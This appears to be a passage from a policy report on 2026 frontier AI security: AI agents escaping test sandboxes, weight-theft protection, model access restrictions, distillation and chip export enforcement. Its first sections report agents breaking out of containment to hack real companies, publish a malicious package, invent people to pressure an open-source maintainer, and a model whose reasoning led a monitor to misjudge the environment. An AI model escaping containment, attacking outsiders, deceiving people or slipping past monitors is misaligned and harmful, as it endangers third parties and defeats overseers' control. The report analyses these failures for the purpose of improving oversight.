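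In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The four incidents comprise seven runs, and Claude was active for between 10 and 34 hours in each. In one, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was online. In another, it scanned about 9,000 targets. Somebody watching these runs live would probably have had hours to step in.

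Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran, or reviewed the records thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic accepts that these measures could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks the wording of the prompt mattered, because telling Claude that it had no internet access gave it a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks testers to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if the environment turns out to have internet access.

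General neglect of security does not explain the gap. In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By its own account, it missed evaluations, especially those handled by outside firms. A company can easily leave a contractor's test environment out when it lists its own systems.

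In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is largely fair. Anthropic found them itself, but only after a rival's disclosure gave it something to look for, and it found the January case only because it was preparing for an outside review.

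In July, Anthropic leaned toward an operational explanation partly because its newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real. For the September reassessment, researchers restarted the models from various points in the original records, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. The newest model usually continued the attack, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, still took offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognize a real system when they were shown individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context.

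These results changed Anthropic's mind, and it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The company's pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. If the sandbox had been properly sealed, Anthropic might have released its models without discovering the misalignment.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that after the incidents Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two weeks. Anthropic now runs a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision first.

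OpenAI's plan relies more on monitors that read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated too. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. The missed case is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's 30-minute rule will be enough by itself, since the 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises an alert.

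### The same kind of error elsewhere

Irregular's tests for other developers had the same gap. On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). Even if Irregular alone made the error, Meta's staff could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed.

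OpenAI also disclosed a case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach. Its model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but the company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the website. The same coincidence had misled Claude in one of Anthropic's incidents, and it also misled Google's Gemini.

In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies through a connection that someone had left open by mistake, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Irregular told Google in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it told the public only in September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time when it found that the company was real. A vice president at Google said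 that the model had "acted appropriately".

That description is generous, since the model had already got into a protected network. Anthropic was also reassured when its model stopped, but when it reran the model, it found that the model usually didn't stop. Three cases that ended well are weak evidence of what Gemini would do in a fourth, and Google has given no sign that it has tried rerunning Gemini in the same way.

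In Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular said the cause was the same issue that had affected the other developers, and that the firm had since fixed all known issues on its side. Incidents at four of the largest American developers therefore trace back to one contractor, and are better counted as one failure with a common cause than as four independent lapses. This makes the industry's record look a little better, but no developer's own checks caught the fault while the tests were running. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing and containment.

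Many lists of these incidents include Moonshot, a Chinese developer, although it did not run the test. Frontier Security, a US startup, was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed. NDTV's *One Of China's Most Powerful AI Models Escaped Its Secure Sandbox* attributes the escape partly to a configuration error. The model looked online for answers to its tasks and attacked nobody. In Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, Frontier's chief executive says Kimi lacks the guardrails of other leading models. The lack of guardrails may be a more serious concern than the escape, because Moonshot has released the model's weights and anyone can run it connected to the internet.

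### Tests with internet access by choice

AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access deliberately allowed for realism. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

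On July 28, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. But the behavior had begun on July 25, and no monitor covered the tests themselves.

AISI writes that its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It had also seen no need to tell models with alignment training not to deceive outsiders. Staff carried out the plan, but it had become outdated. The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its models had done, so AISI had a recent reason to check the plan.

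In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI had a similar problem. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. An agent that cannot succeed within the rules has more reason to break them, although some agents at AISI misbehaved even when the task was solvable. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that tasks can be done, which is routine quality control that few people would think of as containment.

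OpenAI also let agents use the web for research tasks. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that its agents reached patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the breach occurred on June 18, and that OpenAI discovered it on August 11 and first notified the government on September 10. OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox. It said it spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's investigation will also cover why its own systems detected nothing.

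Willison lists several more cases. Agents that OpenAI was training for web research spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, until outside researchers noticed. The Wikimedia Foundation searched its sites and found edits that seem to have begun on May 12. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. OpenAI says that since the Medicare breach it has added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet.

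### Poor security or unexpected capability?

The table shows what went wrong in the design, implementation and model in each main case. Most had problems in all three.

| Case | Design | Implementation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A shared server with unknown flaws linked the sandboxes to the internet; no clear rule for stopping a run | Staff let runs continue after warnings and restarted tests two days after finding a compromise | Agents left the sandbox, worked together and attacked outsiders |
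| Anthropic's four incidents | One layer of defense; mostly after-the-fact reviews | A misunderstanding left the connection open and nobody checked it | Claude discounted signs that its targets were real and took harmful actions |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI tests at Irregular | No effective backup if the seal failed | The same misconfiguration | Models broke into real companies; Google says that Gemini stopped each time |
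| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Unclear | A configuration error in the sandbox | The model looked up answers online but attacked nobody |
| AISI | Deliberate internet access; no live monitoring of the tests | Faulty prompts in some runs | Agents deceived and targeted real people |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Deliberate web access without adequate means to intervene | No lapse known before the breach; slow notification afterwards | The agent got past access restrictions |

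One reading of these events is that developers skipped basic security, and the Irregular cases support it best. An engineer could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox, but apparently no one at Irregular or its customers tried this before the tests. Claude then broke in with basic techniques. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no filters. OpenAI's sandboxing was more elaborate, but many sandboxes shared one login, and agents later took over a machine using a recent, publicly known flaw.

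A competing explanation is that the precautions were reasonable but the models were too capable for them. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in commercial software and coordinated across sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack, and few security teams would have planned for it in early 2026. AISI's settings had been common among evaluators. An open connection in a test of a much weaker model would probably have done little harm, so people who had run such tests without incident had some reason to think their precautions were adequate.

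These grounds were always weaker than they looked. Developers run the tests to find out what a new model can do, so they cannot assume that it is no more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI could fairly cite surprise as an excuse for the first escape in May, but hardly for the restart on July 7, because its own responders had already cleaned up after the agents once.

Both readings seem true for most of these cases. People made familiar errors, such as leaving a connection open or failing to pass on a warning, and more capable models made the consequences much worse. Such errors may also be much more common than the incidents suggest. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a model breaking into an outside system.

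## Restricting who can use or steal powerful models

A sandbox keeps a model from reaching outsiders, but developers also have to stop some outsiders from using or stealing it, which depends on different people. A developer relies mainly on its own staff and suppliers to stop anyone from copying the weights. To limit use to approved customers, someone has to check who the customers are and notice when a stranger is using their login. Staff also have to prevent distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's stronger one. This requires them to spot a pattern across many accounts whose individual questions may look harmless.

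### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of weight theft uses a scale that the research organization RAND proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Several need no hacking, such as bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or breaking into the building. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

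| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Give employees only the access their jobs require; restrict account sharing |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Review vendors' security; train staff to avoid configuration errors; track every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Run an insider threat program; have several people authorize sensitive access; hold suppliers to the company's own standard |
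| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Test employees' integrity now and then; vet investors; put preventing leaks ahead of other goals |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervise everyone who has access; refuse to connect outside equipment even to fix a critical fault |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND thought SL5 was impossible to reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are based on expert opinion, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others doubted any system could much hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

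Giving employees only the access they need, known as least privilege, belongs to SL1 because any company can adopt it. It is harder to maintain because someone has to withdraw access when an employee changes jobs, and the employee has little reason to ask for that. Two-person approval has the same weakness as the surgical checklist in Ontario, since a colleague who approves every request satisfies the rule without protecting anything.

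At SL3, RAND wants software to enforce policies that would otherwise depend on people following them. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a cap on outgoing data slows a thief down even if the staff are careless. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some thought very useful and others thought ineffective and disruptive. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting a few tens at most and others thinking such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

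Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company that guards its own network well can still have its model weights stolen through a careless vendor or a forgotten copy.

### What developers say about their security

In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect and described measures to protect its weights from non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and two-person authorization. It narrowed the standard that same month. Anthropic's (2026) change log for its safety framework shows that the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covers. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception, so a company could apparently meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

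An outside critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the company misses even the narrower target. Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critique takes this to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, so a spy there might start much closer to the model weights than an ordinary thief would. The public cannot inspect Anthropic's security controls, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the critique is right.

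Anthropic gave more detail in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, the company accepts that it could not stop a state that used previously unknown flaws, and it believes no other leading developer could either. The company's report lists ten controls on the weights but redacts its caveats on six of them. The redactions are sensible because the caveats would help a thief, but they leave readers with little idea of how well the controls work.

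Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. New data centers add places to attack, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company vets customers more strictly and obstructs distillation.

In its public roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, when its model weights would be worth far more to a thief. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of these networks and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had done little work on the physical security needed to match.

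Anthropic no longer promises to do all this alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the new version recommends SL4 to the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

Some developers disclose much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some have made no public security commitments. Another developer, citing RAND, promised to make its weights "extremely difficult" to steal, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0% for measurable security thresholds. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, the speaker could give only a personal estimate of developers' security levels because they do not publish them.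 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information. Outsiders can therefore assess what a company promises, but they can seldom check what its staff do.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a detailed standard for the top security level, intended mainly for developers close to automating AI research. It treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against such models to a later version.

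### Leaked weights and stolen secrets

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Weights have leaked, however. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company could get the copies back. In both cases the developer had apparently trusted the wrong recipient, so stronger defenses against hackers would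 not have prevented the leaks.

Insiders can also take knowledge. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The indictment alleged that he had uploaded confidential files to a personal account, and that a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, making it appear that he was there. RAND has since extended its security levels to this sort of know-how. It is harder to contain than weights because a company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, while its methods are also in documents, messages and employees' heads.

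### Contractors with access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group gained access on the day the limited release began. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew from data hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup. The members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the security expert Jeff Brown called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and blamed a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials.

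Anthropic's August report probably describes the same breach. Contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but it learned from an outside tip.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a bigger problem on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run there. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught. This common-cause failure was hard to notice because reviewers never received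 the flagged conversations that might have alerted them.

While Anthropic was carefully choosing which organizations could use Mythos Preview, tens of thousands of people at its vendors were using its other models without a key safeguard. Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet them, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company admits that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor.

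Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, but Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Its previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company had overlooked its contractors here, as it did with the test environments at Irregular.

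Even the existence of Mythos had leaked early, in March. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic's website system published files unless someone changed a setting, and that someone forgot to change it. The same mistake would have revealed nothing if files had been private by default.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Governments can also restrict access to powerful models. On June 2, 2026, a White House executive order set up a voluntary program in which developers could submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, 2026).

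Ten days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

That was faster than OpenAI's response the following month, when it took more than a week to shut down every version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, although finding copies scattered across a research network is harder than closing a public service. Acting so quickly meant that Anthropic's American customers also lost access under an order aimed at foreigners, because the company had no way to tell the two groups apart. Rozenshtein, a law professor, adds that barring foreign employees could keep out some of the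 researchers needed to fix the problem.

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Officials can impose a license requirement by letter, without the usual public process, and had already done so to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible, especially for the weights. But customers who use a model online never receive its weights, and export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to such use.

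An essay in the Harvard Law Review is more doubtful. It notes that the department's own export bureau has said that potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release of technology, which is a problem for any theory based on a model's future answers. The Biden administration had planned a control category covering weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

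The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Both models returned fully on July 1, according to Lawfare. Meanwhile, the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' comparable models. Instead, it pressed OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models at first only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire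 to Licensing* (2026).

There might be good reason to treat the companies differently, because Sacks's complaint was partly that Anthropic had refused a specific request. But the government never published a standard that would let anyone check. The Center for American Progress describes the result as de facto licensing. The people who have to carry out such orders cannot prepare for a rule they have not seen. If Anthropic had known that nationality might matter, it could have started collecting that information and might have kept the models running for its American customers.

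### Distillation

Companies routinely use distillation to build small, cheap models from their own large ones, but US developers object when competitors distill theirs. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop, the agencies alleged that the companies spread millions of requests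 across different accounts and platforms. That would make the pattern hard for any one provider's staff to see.

Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. It is standard, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build a competitor. It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these people have an interest in the answer or are close to someone who does.

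Anthropic has tried to make its models' outputs less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what Fable 5 writes between actions. To test these defenses, Anthropic's researchers trained other models on the altered transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. A bug weakened the paraphrasing in one product for a few days after launch. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

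Anthropic also wants to keep data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, so that its staff can look for suspicious patterns over time. Some customers had chosen Anthropic's option of keeping no data, often for good reasons. To catch dishonest customers, Anthropic therefore has to persuade honest ones to give up some privacy, and those who refuse may go to a competitor that keeps less data.

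### What restrictions achieve when open models follow

All these restrictions lose much of their value once someone releases the weights of an equally capable model. The security blogger who read Anthropic's August report thinks this has already happened, and considers GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, as capable as Mythos 5, though this is one person's opinion. Even if open models are several months behind, restricting today's best model only delays wider access to its capabilities, and the value of that delay depends on what people do during it.

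Early access to a powerful model can help defenders a lot in cybersecurity, because they can fix software flaws before a comparable model becomes public and attackers use it to find them. Anthropic's program for selected organizations found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. But organizations also have to fix the flaws that are found. RAND noted in 2024 that automated scans found known security problems on about 40% of websites, and the owners could presumably have fixed many of them. An organization that takes a year to install updates would not benefit from a six-month head start.

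The case for buying time seems weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body in a few months the way they can patch software. Time would help if governments used it to improve detection or stockpile treatments, but a developer cannot make them do so.

Restrictions can also push users toward models with fewer safeguards. Stratfor warns that the American limits could shift sales to Chinese rivals. A company that loses access to Fable 5 may well install an open model within days, and nobody can cut off access to that model by sending a letter.

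The argument about open models is least persuasive against protecting the weights. Distillation takes time and copies only some of a model's abilities, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and eliminates the lead that the other restrictions were protecting. Protecting the weights matters most for models that a developer uses internally and has not released, since outside customers cannot distill a model they cannot query. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that outsiders would probably find such a model no easier to steal than a public one, and names insiders among the main threats. Protection therefore depends heavily on how well the company screens its staff and on whether colleagues are willing to refuse a request for access.

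## Enforcing export controls on AI chips

Anyone who steals or distills a powerful model still needs chips to run it, and many more to train a better one. The United States therefore restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chips are easier to guard than model weights in some ways, because nobody can copy a chip and a shipment big enough to matter fills trucks. But while a developer keeps its weights on machines it controls, a chip seller hands its product to customers it may barely know, many of them in countries where the United States has few inspectors. The main danger is diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country that the license or law does not allow.

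### From the factory to the courtroom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets the performance limits above which a chip needs a license for China. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, scores about 16,000. The chip's designer calculates the score, so this step depends on the designer's honesty. It also depends on how carefully the factories that make and package chips for other companies check their customers, since a Chinese firm could order controlled chips through a front company. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave those factories extra procedures for these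 checks.

Next, the seller decides whether the sale needs a license. That depends on where the chips are going, what the buyer will use them for, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If the sale needs a license because of a link to China, BIS staff review the application. Until November 2026, the seller needed no license if the buyer presented itself as a Malaysian cloud company with Malaysian owners, so no official had to look at the sale before the chips left.

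Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the seller's own check of its customer. The law forbids a sale if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will end up with a banned user. Compliance staff look for warning signs, such as a young company that orders far more servers than it has room for. They have to rely on the customer's documents and on what they hear from colleagues in sales, who want the deal to go through.

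After delivery, officials may make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are in the right place and with the right user. They usually need the host country's cooperation and have to arrange the visit in advance, which gives a dishonest customer time to prepare. The last stage of enforcement is prosecution. Conspiring to violate the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, which may deter some people, but a conviction does not recover chips that are already in China.

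### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, BIS introduced broad controls on AI chips, based partly on how fast the chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS replaced that measure with performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area, and extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop goods passing through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

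Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. China then restricted imports of it. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. AP reported in March 2026 that Nvidia still included no sales to China in its forecasts. Permitted sales make smuggling harder to spot, because an H200 in a Chinese data center may now be there legally.

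The government also chose to suspend a safeguard. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, because those firms could otherwise buy through subsidiaries with different names. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule until November 10, 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

A larger gap opened because BIS dropped one rule before writing the next. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and capped exports to many countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had also covered sales to Chinese companies'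 subsidiaries abroad, and Commerce did not make clear whether those sales still needed a license until May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance that they did.

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is right to complain about the gap. For a year, an honest compliance officer could not have told a sales team with any confidence what the law was. But the title overstates the evidence. The brief infers the admission from guidance that only stated the requirement and let companies keep running chips they had already bought.

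Chinese companies also found that they could rent the advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a license to send such chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Nobody had spelled out whether this covered a Malaysian data center that kept the chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

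BIS moved to close this route in November 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers already providing that much have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. BIS also began requiring licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

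The rule closes a gap in the design of the controls, but more people can now make it fail. A chip seller must get records of how the data center checks its customers, and the data center must find out who owns those customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the seller must also consider whether a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company. If a data center cannot or will not give enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew. This is a sensible way to stop sellers from ignoring warning signs, but it does little about a data center that lies convincingly.

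BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording already covered much of this remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, and had backed a bill in Congress to change that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS may win the legal argument, but companies that relied on its published advice will be slower to trust its future advice.

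The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue the rule, so the bureau may not have wanted a rule it will have to enforce.

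### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and then sent many of them to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they diverted at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

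A compliance department is a weak safeguard when a board member is working against it. The indictment alleges that Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though the customer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

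The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for the company's audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce officer inspected in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto replicas, and packed the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. It is unclear from the Justice Department's announcement whether the replicas fooled the officer, but by then the real servers had allegedly gone to China.

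Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

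Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company told AP that the alleged conduct violated its policies, and its chief executive has said that the people involved deceived it. In August the company reported that an independent review had found its current senior managers unaware of the scheme, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Nvidia responded to the indictment by calling the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective", and added that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The investigation that led to the arrests may have been rigorous, but it is hard to reconcile effective enforcement with a scheme that prosecutors think ran for about two years.

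### What an inspector can find

Suppose that a share f of the servers on a customer's list has gone missing, and that an inspector picks n servers from the list at random and asks to see each one. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being there. All n are there with probability (1 − f)^n, so the inspector finds a gap with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. (This treats the picks as independent, which is close enough if the list is long.)

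Under these assumptions, inspections should detect large thefts easily, but small ones are harder to find. If half the servers are gone, an inspector who checks five at random will find at least one missing 97% of the time. If 5% are gone, checking twenty will find one missing 64% of the time, and the inspector would need to check 59 to reach 95%.

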